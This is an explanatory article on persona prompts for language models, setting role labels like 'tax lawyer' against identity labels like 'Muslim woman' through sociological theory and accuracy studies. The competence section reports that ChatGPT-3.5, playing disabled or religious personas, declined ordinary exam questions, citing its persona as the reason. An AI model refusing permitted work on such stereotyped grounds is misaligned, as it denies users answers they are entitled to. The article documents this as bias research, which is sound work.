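# Demographic identities and social roles as personas for language models

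## What a persona prompt does and how its labels are sorted

A persona prompt is an instruction that tells a language model to answer as a particular kind of person or character. It can be as short as one sentence, such as "You are a tax lawyer" or "You are a Muslim woman". These two sentences have the same grammar and go in the same place, and researchers often test both kinds of label in the same experiment. The field's vocabulary makes it easy to miss that the first label names a job, while the second names a gender and a religion.

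### From the system message to the answer

A language model is a program that reads text and computes how probable each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is. It picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. Chat software puts a conversation into a fixed layout before the model reads it. The layout usually starts with a system message, which the developer writes and the user rarely sees. The user's question comes next, followed by a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The reply is the text the model adds after that marker.

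The persona normally goes into the system message. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, used a typical recipe: the sentence "You are a {persona}" as the system message, or at the start of the prompt for models that have no such slot, followed by the task, the input and a formatting instruction. In one of their examples the system message makes the model a woman, and the user message asks for the value of (1+i)^10 with four options to choose from. The model must reply with a letter only. (The answer is 32i, whoever is answering.)

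Changing the persona changes the prompt but not the model's parameters, the numbers fixed by training. Every later prediction depends on the text of the prompt. If "Muslim woman" replaces "tax lawyer" above the question "Can I deduct the cost of my home office?", the model computes new probabilities for each word of the reply. In a multiple-choice test, the effect is a change in the probabilities of four letters. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (Poonia and Jain, 2025) uses only student personas, such as "Asian student" and "good student", so that the prompts differ by a single token, and records how far the probability of the correct letter moves.

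A chat model already has a character before it is given a persona. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes where that character comes from. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text by and about all sorts of people. Predicting the next line of a story about two rival colleagues, for example, takes some representation of what each of them wants, so the model ends up able to imitate many characters. Developers then format the input as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", and in a later phase, post-training, they reinforce helpful and accurate replies in the Assistant's turns. The result is the default assistant, the helpful character that a chat model plays when nobody assigns it another. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete this account of model behaviour is, but it is workable for persona prompts, which are used to put a different character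 in the default assistant's place.

A model asked to play a persona often still identifies as an AI assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) prompted three open-weight models to play 275 characters, with five system prompts and 240 questions for each. Another model then sorted the replies into three groups. In full role-playing, the reply takes on the character and never mentions being an AI. In partial role-playing, the model still identifies as an AI but shows some of the character's attributes. In the third group, the model does not take on the role. When the role was close to the default assistant, the models typically took it on but still identified as AI. As lawyers, for example, they described themselves as language models that can give legal advice.

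"You are a tax lawyer" may well produce the ordinary assistant with a legal slant, because an assistant can do a lawyer's work without being a person. It is harder to picture an equivalent for "You are a Muslim woman", because that identity is not defined by any kind of work. Some models refuse to take on identities at all. Luz de Araujo and Roth quote a reply in which a model said it could not be a gay person because an AI has no gender or personal experiences. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, had to discard replies in which the model dropped its demographic persona and answered as an AI assistant.

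### Whom the label describes

The same label can describe the user instead of the model. "You are talking to a Muslim woman" keeps the default assistant but tells it about its audience. *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (Tseng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) organizes its survey of the field around this distinction. It uses "role-playing" when the persona belongs to the model and "personalization" when it belongs to the user and the system adapts its recommendations, search results or lessons to that person. *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023) tested the same labels in both wordings and found only a small difference in accuracy. User descriptions mostly raise questions about how a model treats people, while the comparison of roles with identities concerns prompts that tell the model who it is.

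Product designers use "persona prompt" in another sense, to mean a prompt whose output is a persona. Salminen, Amin and Jansen (2025), in *Using AI for User Representation*, collected 83 such prompts from 27 articles, and most of them ask a model to write the profile of a fictitious customer or user. If a prompt does give the model a role, it is that of a helper, such as an assistant to a social science researcher.

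A label that applies to the model can be worded in many ways. Lutz and colleagues reviewed 47 papers and found three formats: a direct assignment ("You are a Hispanic woman"), a third-person one ("Think of a Hispanic woman"), and a mock interview in which the speaker has already stated a race or gender. They also found three ways to signal the group: a plain descriptor, a category with a value ("a person of gender 'female'"), or a name, such as "Ms. Garcia". Names work because titles and surnames are associated with gender and ethnicity, but a surname doesn't indicate a job such as tax lawyer, so this method can't be used for occupations.

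### Four uses, and what counts as success

People write persona prompts for four main purposes. The first is to get better answers by giving the model an expert's role. Tseng and colleagues describe software projects in which several copies of a model act as technology chief, engineer and tester and pass work to each other, and medical systems that cast the model as a doctor. The second is to create characters, such as the celebrities and fictional figures in companion apps and video games. The third is to simulate survey respondents, which social scientists do by asking the model to answer as a member of some group would. The fourth is to audit bias by assigning the model a group identity and checking whether its output gets worse. Wan, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Are Personalized Stochastic Parrots More Dangerous?*, told models to speak like a member of a given group and scored the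 replies for five kinds of harm, including offensive language and agreement with stereotypes.

The same shift in output can be a success for one of these purposes and a failure for another. Lutz and colleagues apply both standards in one study. They hold that simulated groups should differ when the model answers opinion polls, because real groups do, but that the model should not set people apart by race or gender alone when it writes self-descriptions. Wan and colleagues say an ideal model would be equally harmless under every persona.

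*Whose Personae?* (2025), a review of persona experiments, urges researchers to state the task that a persona is meant for. This matters when comparing roles with identities, because researchers often use occupations in tests of accuracy and identities in surveys and audits. An apparent difference between the two kinds of label may therefore come from the tests.

### Why wording needs its own control

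Suppose a model scores two points higher on a quiz when told to be a tax lawyer than when told to be a Muslim woman. That gap alone is weak evidence that the personas caused it, since models change their answers when a prompt changes in trivial ways, and any two sentences might have produced a similar gap. A careful experiment therefore includes two further conditions.

In the no-persona baseline, the researcher leaves out the persona sentence. Comparing results with this baseline shows whether a persona raises or lowers the model's scores. The name is slightly misleading, because a chat model without an assigned persona still plays the default assistant.

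Control personas measure the effect of wording. Luz de Araujo and Roth had GPT-4 write 29 paraphrases of "helpful assistant", making a set of 30 with the original, including "supportive aide", "proficient sidekick" and the "fruitful facilitator" of their title. Since these all mean roughly the same thing, differences in their results should come from phrasing. The ordinary personas varied more than the controls in every kind of test, and the controls mostly stayed near the no-persona baseline. This is decent evidence that a persona's content matters, not only its wording.

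The comparison of 162 ordinary personas with 30 controls has some flaws. The distance between the best and worst labels tends to grow with the number of labels, which makes the personas' effect look larger relative to the controls. On the other hand, "dependable underling" and "competent second-in-command" differ in rank as well as wording, so the controls probably vary a little more than pure paraphrases would. A larger worry is that the controls all restate one helper role. They show how sensitive a model is to rewording "assistant", but its sensitivity to rewording an identity may differ. For example, "black person" and "african american person" drew very different refusal rates from some models. A proper control for "You are a Muslim woman" would include paraphrases of "Muslim woman". Lutz and colleagues partly address this by using two phrasings of every template. Zheng and colleagues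 compare their personas with a prompt that has no role, and add a second version of each persona sentence that begins with "Imagine".

### How the literature sorts the labels

*From Persona to Personalization* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of role-playing systems, divides personas into three types. A character persona is a known figure, real or fictional. An individualized persona is a profile that a system builds from one person's data and keeps updating. A demographic persona is anything else, including occupations, genders, ethnic groups and personality types, so the tax lawyer and the Muslim woman both belong to this type. The survey's sample prompt for a demographic persona is "You are a mathematician".

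Chen and colleagues sort personas mainly by where the information about them comes from. They say demographic personas draw on the "statistical stereotypes" in the model. Its training text includes plenty about mathematicians and about women, so a short prompt is enough to evoke either one. A fictional character may need excerpts from the novel, and an individual needs personal records. This division is useful for someone building a chatbot, but it doesn't separate a job from a religion, because the model has general text about both.

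The 21 single-attribute personas in *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (2026), such as "Female" and "Muslim", are closer to identity labels, but their seven categories include education and loneliness as well as race, religion and political view.

UniversalPersona, the collection that Wan and colleagues built for their audit, mixes the kinds of persona more thoroughly. They define a model's persona as a statement about the demographic identity of a group, but they include profession among their nine dimensions, so an anesthesiologist counts as a demographic identity. Three of the dimensions also contain more specific entries: particular jobs under profession, names such as "Yumi from Japan" under race, and politicians under ideology. Luz de Araujo and Roth, who reused the whole set, put those entries in separate categories, for a total of 12. Of the 162 labels, 67 are professions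 and 56 are group identities in a broad sense that includes education, social class and medical conditions. The other 39 are 27 political figures, from Rosa Luxemburg to Adolf Hitler, and 12 first names with a country attached.

Zheng and colleagues also test 162 personas, but the matching number is a coincidence. They compiled their list separately, for a study of factual accuracy. It contains what they call social roles, made up of 112 occupations and 50 interpersonal roles such as mother, friend and boss. A mention of "162 personas" in a summary could therefore refer to either set.

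| | UniversalPersona | Social role set |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled by | Wan and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues |
| Built to test | Harmful output | Accuracy on factual questions |
| Human occupations | 67 | 92 |
| AI systems | None | 20 |
| Interpersonal roles | No such category | 50 |
| Group identities | 56 | No such category |
| Named people | 39 | None |
| Includes "lawyer" | Yes | Yes |
| Includes a label for women or for Muslims as such | Yes, both | No |

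The social role set is the more consistent of the two, but some of its labels fit their categories poorly. Of the 112 "occupations", 92 are human and 20 are AI roles such as "chatbot" and "Legal Research AI". "Partisan" is listed as an occupation under politics and "foreigner" as an interpersonal role, though both sound more like group memberships. Zheng and colleagues also included seven words for a mother among the interpersonal roles, from "mamma" to "mum", as a check on wording.

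Poonia and Jain do not sort their labels this way. They say in a footnote that they use "persona" and "identity" interchangeably, and their 16 labels include races, colours, and good and bad qualities. Every label also contains the word "student", which names a social role. An "Asian student" therefore combines an identity with a role, while a "good student" is someone who performs the role well.

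Chen and colleagues classify a tax lawyer as a demographic persona, whereas Zheng and colleagues classify the same lawyer as a social role and have no entry for a Muslim woman. This inconsistency matters only if professions and group identities affect a model differently. In that case, an average over 67 professions and 56 group identities would not accurately describe either set, and the word "persona" would refer to two different things.

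## What separates a social role from a social identity

Social scientists were classifying labels like these long before chatbots existed, but they never agreed on a rule for telling a role from an identity. Such a rule can still be built from one anthropologist's 1930s vocabulary and two later theories of the self, identity theory and social identity theory.

### Linton on status and role

The vocabulary comes from *The Study of Man* (1936), a textbook by the American anthropologist Ralph Linton. In *Ralph Linton (1936), Identity Politics, and the Concept of Ascribed Status*, the blogger albrt (2026) searched academic articles for the idea of ascription and found that nearly all of them cite Linton's book.

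Linton called each position in a pattern of reciprocal behaviour, such as employer or employee, a status. The word doesn't refer to prestige here. A status is a collection of rights and duties, and a person performs a role by putting them into effect. Linton compared a status to the driver's seat of a family car. The controls stay the same whichever family member drives, but some drive better than others.

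Everyone has many statuses at once. Linton's example is a Mr. Jones, who is a citizen, an attorney, a Mason, a Methodist and Mrs. Jones's husband. Linton treated all of these as positions with rights and duties, which makes it hard to separate roles, such as a job or a marriage, from identities, such as a nationality or a religion.

Linton did divide statuses into two kinds, but on different grounds. Society assigns an ascribed status without regard to a person's abilities, usually by sex, age, family or caste. An achieved status calls for special qualities, and people compete for it. He saw the division as a compromise. Training works best if it starts early, but talent for generalship or the violin shows late, so a society that waited for it would lose years of training. If society assigns most positions at birth, people will at least do the work passably.

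Linton's distinction between ascribed and achieved positions does not match the distinction between identities and roles, because how someone gets into a position is separate from what the position requires. Sex and age are demographic categories, but in Linton's examples they came with duties. Tasmanian women hunted seals. In Madagascar, men prepared the rice terraces and women transplanted the rice. Comanche custom required a man to be an aggressive warrior in his prime and a gentle peacemaker in old age, and some old men made the change badly. People can also choose an identity, for example by converting to a religion.

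Linton pointed out that ascribed statuses limit who can compete for achieved ones. He wrote that in the America of 1936 a Black or Native American candidate could not become President, although no formal rule prevented it.

Later writers also use the two terms inconsistently. Oxford University Press' *Social Roles, Interaction, and Organization*, a textbook overview, defines an ascribed status as one that a person is born into or enters involuntarily, which would include being a widow. But Anthropology Tutorials' *Status and Role* lists "widow" as an achieved status. It also lists "mother" as achieved, although Linton counted the tie between mother and child among the grounds for ascription. According to albrt, the sociologist Talcott Parsons observed in 1951 that people often treat an achieved status as a fixed attribute once it comes with a credential. For example, people still think of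 a doctor as a doctor at a dinner party.

### Identity theory: a self made of roles

The sociologist Sheldon Stryker founded identity theory in the 1960s, and Peter Burke later developed a second strand of it. *Identity Theory* (Desrochers, Andreassi and Thompson, 2004) summarizes the idea both strands share, that the self is a collection of identities and each one comes from occupying a role. If you ask people who they are, many of their answers will be roles, such as "a father" or "an accountant".

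A role in this theory always has a counter-role, as teacher does in student. The two sides see the situation differently, and according to Stets and Burke (2000), in *Identity Theory and Social Identity Theory*, their interests often compete, so they have to negotiate who does what. A class or a family holds together because its members do different things that complement each other.

Stryker's strand of identity theory is about which of a person's identities will come up. He defined an identity's salience as the probability that a person will invoke it across situations. *Identity Theory*, by Stets and Serpe, gives the example of a man who mentions that he has become a grandparent during a professional talk unrelated to families. An identity becomes more salient as more of a person's relationships, and closer ones, depend on it.

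Burke's strand is about what happens once an identity is active. The central process is self-verification, which works like a thermostat. A man's standard for himself as a husband is his set of ideas about what kind of husband he is. He compares this standard with how he is behaving and how his wife seems to see him. He feels good when they match, and when they don't, he feels bad and changes his behaviour until they do. Stets and Serpe add that a mismatch in either direction is unpleasant, so a man whose wife thinks he is a better husband than he believes he is will also feel some pressure to behave less well.

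Researchers have also looked for the effect in marriages. Desrochers and colleagues report a 1999 study in which Cast and Burke compared people's views of themselves as spouses with their partners' views of them. People whose partners agreed with them had higher self-esteem, and the couples were less likely to have separated or divorced years later. This fits the theory, although a happy marriage could just as easily have produced the agreement. Either way, the husband can verify this identity only if his wife shares his view of himself as a spouse.

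### Social identity theory: a self made of groups

Social identity theory came from psychology. Henri Tajfel wanted to explain prejudice and conflict between groups without attributing them to individual personalities, and he worked on this with John Turner from the early 1970s. In 1972 Tajfel defined social identity as a person's knowledge that they belong to certain groups, together with the emotion and value they attach to belonging. *The Social Identity Perspective* (Hogg, Abrams and colleagues, 2004) quotes this definition in its history of the field.

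A social identity carries no duties, and the early experiments involved none. In the minimal conditions that Tajfel's team started from, as Reicher (2016) describes them, participants knew only that one other person belonged to their own group and another did not, and they never interacted with either. Participants still tended to favour their own group when they divided rewards.

Turner and his students later worked out the mental process, which they called depersonalization, meaning a shift from "I" to "we". People represent a group by a prototype, a loose set of attributes that members share and that distinguish them from outsiders. The prototype is usually closer to an ideal member than to an average one, because it exaggerates the contrast with some other group. When people think of themselves as members, they see themselves in terms of the prototype and act on its norms.

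Hogg and colleagues give the example of two Canadians who meet in a desert. The two may start to feel and act like Canadians, though they have no work to divide and neither is the other's counterpart. The group that matters is Canadians in general, not the pair. A person can act as a group member even when alone. Most researchers in this tradition hold that a group needs at least three people, whereas a mother and one child are enough for a role.

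The prototype also changes with the comparison. A Canadian thinking about Americans will probably come up with different national traits from one thinking about the French. Which category people use depends on how readily it comes to mind and how well it fits the situation. Hogg and colleagues say that gender and race often come to mind first, and that people move on to other categories, such as religion, political orientation or profession, if those explain little.

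Profession is on that list, so "social identity" in Tajfel's sense is broader than "demographic identity". It covers women, Muslims and Canadians, but also nurses whenever they think of themselves as "we".

### Do the theories differ in kind?

Followers of identity theory and social identity theory ignored each other for a long time. *A Tale of Two Theories* (Hogg, Terry and White, 1995) found the theories remarkably similar in outlook but in "parallel but separate universes". It still found marked differences in their level of analysis, the part played by relations between groups, how roles relate to groups, and what makes an identity salient. It traced most of these differences to the theories' origins in sociology and psychology. It suggested that identity theory may be better for studying lasting identities and interactions between individuals, and social identity theory for studying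 relations between groups and the mental processes involved.

Stets and Burke answered that the differences are mostly ones of emphasis, and that merging the two theories would benefit both. Their main example is "teacher," which is a role within a school, with expectations about how its holder treats students. It is also a category, and teachers can see themselves as a group in contrast to students or business people. They argued that a person always has a role and belongs to a group at the same time, so the two are hard to separate in analysis or in data.

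The argument is right about people, but having both kinds of identity doesn't make them the same, just as height and weight are different measurements even though everyone has both. Stets and Burke themselves distinguish the two by what each consists of. A group identity rests on members seeing and doing things alike, while a role identity rests on people doing different things that depend on each other. They connect this to Émile Durkheim's contrast between societies held together by likeness ("mechanical" solidarity) and by interdependence ("organic" solidarity), although they swap the two names.

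The line between a social role and a social identity is less certain. Stets and Burke write of masculinity as a gender "role" identity. In their later handbook chapter, Stets and Serpe put gender with race and class among the large social structures that can give people a group identity. By then identity theory covered role, group and personal identities, so the merger had partly happened, but the distinction remained. Hogg and colleagues say psychologists have not settled whether identities that come from a relationship with a particular person are social or personal.

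In a persona prompt, the word "teacher" can invoke either a social role or a social identity. If a model has been told "You are a teacher", the role matters when it is asked to explain fractions, but it has to answer as a member of a group when asked whether teachers deserve higher pay.

### Four tests for a label

The four tests below combine these sources' definitions, with some support from experiments on how people read role words. None of the sources offers a checklist for sorting labels.

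The duty test comes from Linton's matching halves and from counter-roles. A label passes if it implies obligations to someone in a corresponding position, as "nurse" implies obligations to patients. Readers seem to apply something like this test automatically. Silicon Canals' *I need this truck moved, you’re making me late for work* describes an experiment that the Yale psychologists Aaron Baker, Yarrow Dunham and Julian Jara-Ettinger published in August 2026. In one of its stories, someone complains about a truck to a person who doesn't own it. That person and the owner are either both postal workers or both customers. Across three such stories, readers spent about 213 milliseconds longer on the final words of the customer version. A postal worker can plausibly answer for a colleague's truck, but a customer's role doesn't include responsibility for another customer's vehicle.

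The performance test is whether a person can do the thing well or badly, as with Linton's drivers. People also talk about "a bad Republican", but they usually mean someone who breaks with other Republicans and so fails to match the prototype. A bad nurse may closely resemble other nurses and still give patients the wrong dose. Only failures like the nurse's count for this test.

Linton's achieved statuses suggest the exit test, which is whether people can enter and leave the position during their lives. Entry often takes more than a decision. *Institutional Actors*, a study by Noyes, Keil and Dunham of what children understand about roles, points out that signing an executive order or officiating at a wedding is possible only because an institution exists. The community must also recognize the person who does it as a president or an officiant.

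Finally, a label passes the knowledge test if its holder needs to know things that other people don't. Linton remarked that an employer need not know the employee's techniques, and the employee need not know the employer's accounting. *Roles guide rapid inferences about agent knowledge and behavior* (Baker, Dunham and Jara-Ettinger, 2024) showed that readers make such inferences from a single word. When a story mentioned a mechanic, readers expected the mechanic to take the car keys rather than the phone, and to have private information about the car. They found events that broke these expectations more surprising, and were more likely to misremember those events.

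A person's identity is also evidence of what they know. A Muslim is more likely than a non-Muslim to know when Ramadan begins. But someone can be Muslim without knowing the date, whereas a mechanic needs to know about engines to do the job.

### Nine labels

| Label | Duties to a counterpart | Done well or badly | Can enter and leave | Requires knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Yes, to patients | Yes | Yes | Yes |
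| Imam of a mosque | Yes, to a congregation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Republican senator | Yes, to constituents | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Goldsmith by caste | Yes, to customers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Student | Yes, to teachers | Yes | Yes | Little |
| Mother | Yes, to a child | Yes | Enters, rarely leaves | Some |
| Citizen | Diffuse | Partly | Sometimes | Little |
| Refugee | Mostly rights | No | Yes, seldom by choice | No |
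| Republican voter | No | No | Yes | No |

A nurse is a clear example of a social role. An imam and a senator also pass every test for a role, but they are not purely roles, because an imam is also a Muslim and a Republican senator is also a Republican.

A Republican senator and a Republican voter share a party and differ only in position. Davis (1942), a sociologist building on Linton, distinguished an office from a status in general. An office is a position in a deliberately created organization. It has specific and limited rules, and its holder has more often achieved it than inherited it. A Senate seat is an office in this sense. A voter may feel a duty to turn out on election day, but being a Republican voter adds no further task and no one to serve. It mainly helps predict the voter's opinions.

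A mother has about the strongest duties of anyone in the table, yet she does badly on two of the tests. She can lose custody of a child, and most people will go on calling her its mother. And she becomes one on the day of the birth, whatever she knows about babies by then. The word also tells you her gender. Stets and Serpe note that a mother identity and a feminine gender identity share the meanings of care and nurturance, so acting on one expresses the other. (Alice Eagly's social role theory traces gender stereotypes to overlaps of this kind.)

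"Student" separates duty from knowledge more clearly. Students owe their teachers work, and grades measure how well they do it. But the label suggests someone who doesn't know the subject yet. A medical student knows more medicine than most people but less than the doctor teaching the class.

Citizens have duties, such as paying taxes and serving on juries, and people speak of good and bad citizens. But citizens owe those duties to a state or to everyone at once, and most people get their citizenship at birth, though some acquire or renounce it later. Citizenship is hard to classify as a role or an identity because a small change in wording can change the answer. "Canadian citizen" brings to mind a legal position with rights and duties, while "Canadian" brings to mind an identity that two strangers would share if they met in a desert, and both labels usually fit the same person.

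A refugee enters the position unwillingly and can leave it by going home or settling elsewhere. Because entry is involuntary, the status is ascribed on the textbook definition, even for someone who becomes a refugee at fifty. The special obligations in the relationship fall mostly on the state that gives protection. Refugees have experiences that others lack, but being a refugee requires no knowledge and isn't something a person can be skilled at. For many people it is also what Everett Hughes called a master status, one that overshadows their other statuses.

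A goldsmith by caste is the hardest case for any simple rule separating roles from identities. Linton described an orthodox Hindu who can never change caste but may become the best goldsmith in a group of goldsmiths, admired by people who understand the work. (Linton overstated how contented caste members were, but the example doesn't depend on that.) This man has customers, a craft and a reputation to lose, but he chose none of them. Linton also explained how such groups can form. People with a skill gain a favoured position, pass it to their children and keep others out. A caste can later lose its link to a trade. If the descendants of goldsmiths become accountants, people can still learn something about their family from the caste name, but no longer what they can do.

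The exit test therefore has to be dropped, because it counts a Republican voter as having a role, like a nurse, but excludes a working goldsmith. How people enter and leave a position is useful to know, but it does not determine whether the position is a role. The duty and performance tests nearly always agree because anyone who has a duty can fail at it, so they are closer to one test than two. Knowledge usually comes with occupations, but a student or a mother can have a role without much of it.

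Social roles form a cluster with no sharp boundary. At the centre are positions such as nurse, which come with duties to particular people and the knowledge to carry them out. Mother and student are a little further out, and citizen is near the edge. Refugee and Republican voter fall outside. So do "woman" and "Muslim", at least where being one doesn't come with assigned work of the kind Linton found in Madagascar.

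It makes more sense to rate a label twice, once for what it requires its holder to do and once for how strongly it places that person in a group, than to put it on a single scale from role to identity. The imam, the senator and the caste goldsmith would belong at both ends of a single scale. "Tax lawyer" rates high for what it requires and fairly low for group membership, and "Muslim woman" is the reverse, so a comparison of the two changes both. The knowledge test matters separately, because it gives the most direct reason to expect that a persona might improve a model's answers to factual questions. A lawyer and a mother differ on that test, although Zheng and colleagues classed both as social roles.

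## Competence: when a persona changes the quality of answers

A tax lawyer has to know tax law, whereas a Muslim woman may know a lot about it or nothing. If a model answers a tax question about home offices better as the lawyer than with no persona, the prompt has worked as intended. If it answers worse as the Muslim woman, most people would call that a bias. The two changes could be equally large, so you can't tell which is a bias from accuracy scores alone; you first need a view of how each persona should affect the answers.

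### Three standards for accuracy

In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) reviewed 21 papers that used personas to improve performance, and found that most of them didn't separate the relevant parts of a persona from the irrelevant ones. They then proposed three standards, each with its own metric.

Expertise advantage means that an expert in the subject of a task should do at least as well as no persona. The bar is low because a good model should be competent without a prompt that calls it an expert. If M(p, T) is the share of correct answers on task T with persona p, and ∅ stands for no persona, the metric is

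Adv(p, T) = M(p, T) − M(∅, T)

and it should not be negative.

Robustness concerns attributes that are irrelevant to the task, such as a name or a favourite colour, and so should not affect performance. The metric is the lowest Adv (the worst case) in a set of irrelevant personas, and a perfect result is zero. If a model scores 70% with no persona and 70%, 69% and 64% under three different names, its robustness is −6 points.

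Fidelity concerns attributes that are relevant to the task and can be ranked. A graduate persona should outperform one with only primary schooling, and an algebra expert should outperform a history expert at algebra. Kendall's τ measures how well the observed ranking matches the expected one. It is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Three levels make three pairs, so a single reversed pair gives (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. A perfect match gives 1 and a complete reversal gives −1.

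Luz de Araujo and colleagues applied these metrics to nine open-weight models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, on 27 tasks in mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge. They wrote some expert personas by hand and had a model generate others to fit each question, at three levels of detail. For a history question, the persona might be an expert in history, ancient history or Minoan civilization.

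Expert personas mostly met the first standard, doing at least as well as no persona on 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. Often they only matched it. Mid-level expert personas significantly improved Llama-3.1-70B, one of the best cases, on 37% of tasks. With the most specialized expert personas, Gemma-2-27B did significantly worse on 22% of tasks, twice as many as it improved on.

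Robustness was much worse. Names or colours significantly affected performance on 14% to 59% of tasks, usually for the worse, and the largest drops were almost 30 percentage points. Larger models did no better. The metric picks out the worst result, and the worst of twelve names will often look bad by chance. But a regression that included all the irrelevant personas also found a significant loss. Irrelevant details therefore do seem to reduce performance, though a 30-point drop is an extreme case.

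An irrelevant sentence in the prompt can evidently lower a score by itself. "Your favorite color is green" carries no known stereotype about mathematics, yet colour personas had significant effects on 59% of tasks on Llama-3.1-70B. Names such as Muhammad and Fatima suggest a religion and a gender, so prejudice could explain lower scores with those personas, but a researcher needs further evidence to show that it does.

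None of these personas includes an explicit race, religion or gender. Guerra-Solano and Li (2026), in *Persona Non Grata*, extend the standard to such labels. They expect a biologist persona to reflect a biologist's abilities on biology questions, but hold that a persona's race should not affect its performance in mathematics.

### What identities did to ChatGPT-3.5

Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Runs Deep*, had already shown how badly a model could fail that standard. They gave the June 2023 version of ChatGPT-3.5 19 personas from five groups: disability, religion, race, gender and politics. The labels included "a physically-disabled person", "a Religious person" and "a lifelong Republican". The model then took 24 tests. Twenty-two came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers school, college and professional subjects, and the other two tested sports reasoning and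 Python programming. Each score is an average of nine runs, three for each of three wordings of the persona instruction. The researchers saw no justifiable reason for any of the personas to score lower on any of the tests.

The main comparison was with the persona "a human", which scored about the same as no persona. It is a good control because it used the same instructions, so only the identity changes.

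When answering as a physically disabled person or a religious person, the model lost more than 35% of its accuracy on average. These are relative losses, so a fall from 60% to 39% correct would count as 35%. The disabled persona did significantly worse than an able-bodied one on 23 of the 24 tests. The religious persona's losses varied more by subject, from 11% in world history to 69% in college chemistry. Four in five personas did significantly worse on at least one test, though "a man", "a woman" and "a Caucasian person" showed no significant drop overall.

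The model often gave its persona as the reason for not answering. As a physically disabled person, it said it could not do mathematical calculations or "physically perform" legal research. As a Trump supporter, it declined a question about transition metals, saying it believed in supporting the President's policies rather than focusing on science. These abstentions made up 58% of the disabled persona's errors, 49% of the religious persona's and 35% of the atheist's, but less than 11% for personas defined by race, gender or politics. They lower accuracy because a blind guess among four options would be right a quarter of the time.

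When asked directly, the same model said that physical disability has nothing to do with mathematical ability. But when it answered as a physically disabled person, it cited the disability as a reason for not doing the mathematics. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model's training against bias had only a surface effect.

More charitably, the model may have been responding to what the instructions seemed to request, since one of them told it to mirror the persona's "knowledge and abilities". The wording did matter, as one of the three instructions raised the disabled persona's average drop from 40% to 53%. But the "human" persona showed no drop under the same instructions, so the idea that a physically disabled person can't do algebra had to come from the model.

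Abstentions don't account for the whole effect. Gupta and colleagues also compared pairs of personas on only the questions both had tried to answer. The Trump supporter persona still scored 39% lower than the Obama supporter persona in college mathematics, though the exact figure is uncertain because that test has 99 questions and the comparison used a single run. Errors like these are harder to notice than refusals because the reply looks like an ordinary wrong answer.

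Adding instructions not to refuse, not to make stereotypical assumptions, or to treat the persona as being as competent as any human left the gaps about the same or widened them. Adding an occupation worked much better, because it gave the persona the competence that the model had treated as missing. The gap shrank considerably when "a physically disabled person" became "a physically disabled historian" for history questions, or a lawyer for legal ones. A general instruction to assume expertise in the subject worked less well.

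### Whether expert roles help

An occupation can undo this kind of damage, but it rarely raises scores when there is no damage to undo. Zheng and colleagues tested their 162 social roles on 2,410 MMLU questions, using models from four open-weight families. No role did significantly better than a prompt without one. Most made no difference and some lowered scores. For two of the Qwen2.5 models, no role had a significant effect.

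Matching the role to the subject helped only slightly, raising accuracy by 0.4 percentage points in a regression across models. At that rate, on a test of 250 law questions, a model given a lawyer persona would get one more answer right than a model given an unrelated persona.

Zheng and colleagues found that accuracy rose a lot if they picked the best role for each question afterwards. Much of that gain could be luck, because they tried 162 roles on each four-option question. A real benefit should follow some pattern, and the researchers trained classifiers to look for one. Most of their selection methods barely beat choosing a role at random, and for the Qwen model they did worse.

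Luz de Araujo and Roth found a clearer benefit from expertise, but only on narrow subjects. They ranked all their personas, the control personas and the no-persona prompt from 1 to 193 by accuracy. They then checked where the relevant experts ranked on all of MMLU, on their broad field and on their own subject.

| Expert personas | Average rank, all of MMLU | Average rank, broad field | Average rank, own subject | Best expert, own subject | No persona, own subject |
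|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law (2) | 75 | 44 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Technology (3) | 60 | 26 | 23 | 5 | 22 |
| Psychologist (1) | 56 | 20 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Health (11) | 91 | 73 | 59 | 4 | 1 |

In every row, the expert personas did better as the questions got closer to their work, which suggests that the label's meaning affects the models' answers. But compared with using no persona, only the psychologist improved accuracy on average. In law and computer science, the best expert beat using no persona but the average expert did not, so a user would need to know in advance which label to pick. The health group did worst, perhaps because it includes an orthodontist, an optometrist and a veterinarian, whose training is a poor match for general medicine. All these expert personas lowered accuracy on questions outside their own subject.

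The best evidence that a persona can improve answers comes from the tailored expert personas tested by Luz de Araujo and colleagues. In their regression, the mid-level and most specialized experts did significantly better than the model with no persona, while broad and handwritten experts did not. Each step towards greater specialization added 0.8 points.

However, the generating model had seen the question, so the persona could contain a hint. One of the sample personas it learned from was an expert in "elastic collisions", for a problem about an elastic collision. Another was an expert in applying information from a passage even when it contradicts prior knowledge, for a task designed to test that skill. These personas are closer to advice about the question than to descriptions of a person. A user who writes "You are a physicist" before knowing what the questions will be may not get the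 same benefit.

Expert personas may improve the presentation of an answer more than its correctness. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that short expert personas lowered MMLU accuracy from 71.6% to 68.0%, and long ones to 66.3%. On open-ended tasks scored by another model, they raised ratings for writing, role-play and extracting information from text, but lowered them for coding and mathematics. In one example, a writing-expert persona improved an email to a supervisor by adding a subject line and specific requests for feedback. In another, a model without a persona correctly gave 35/36 as the chance of rolling at least 3 with two dice, but with a mathematics persona it counted nine outcomes below 3, when there is only one.

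Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona shifts the model toward following instructions and away from recalling facts. That would explain why longer personas reduce accuracy more, though the accuracy figures aren't a direct test of this. It would also mean that a lawyer persona might make legal advice sound better while making it slightly less reliable.

### What the label implies about the task

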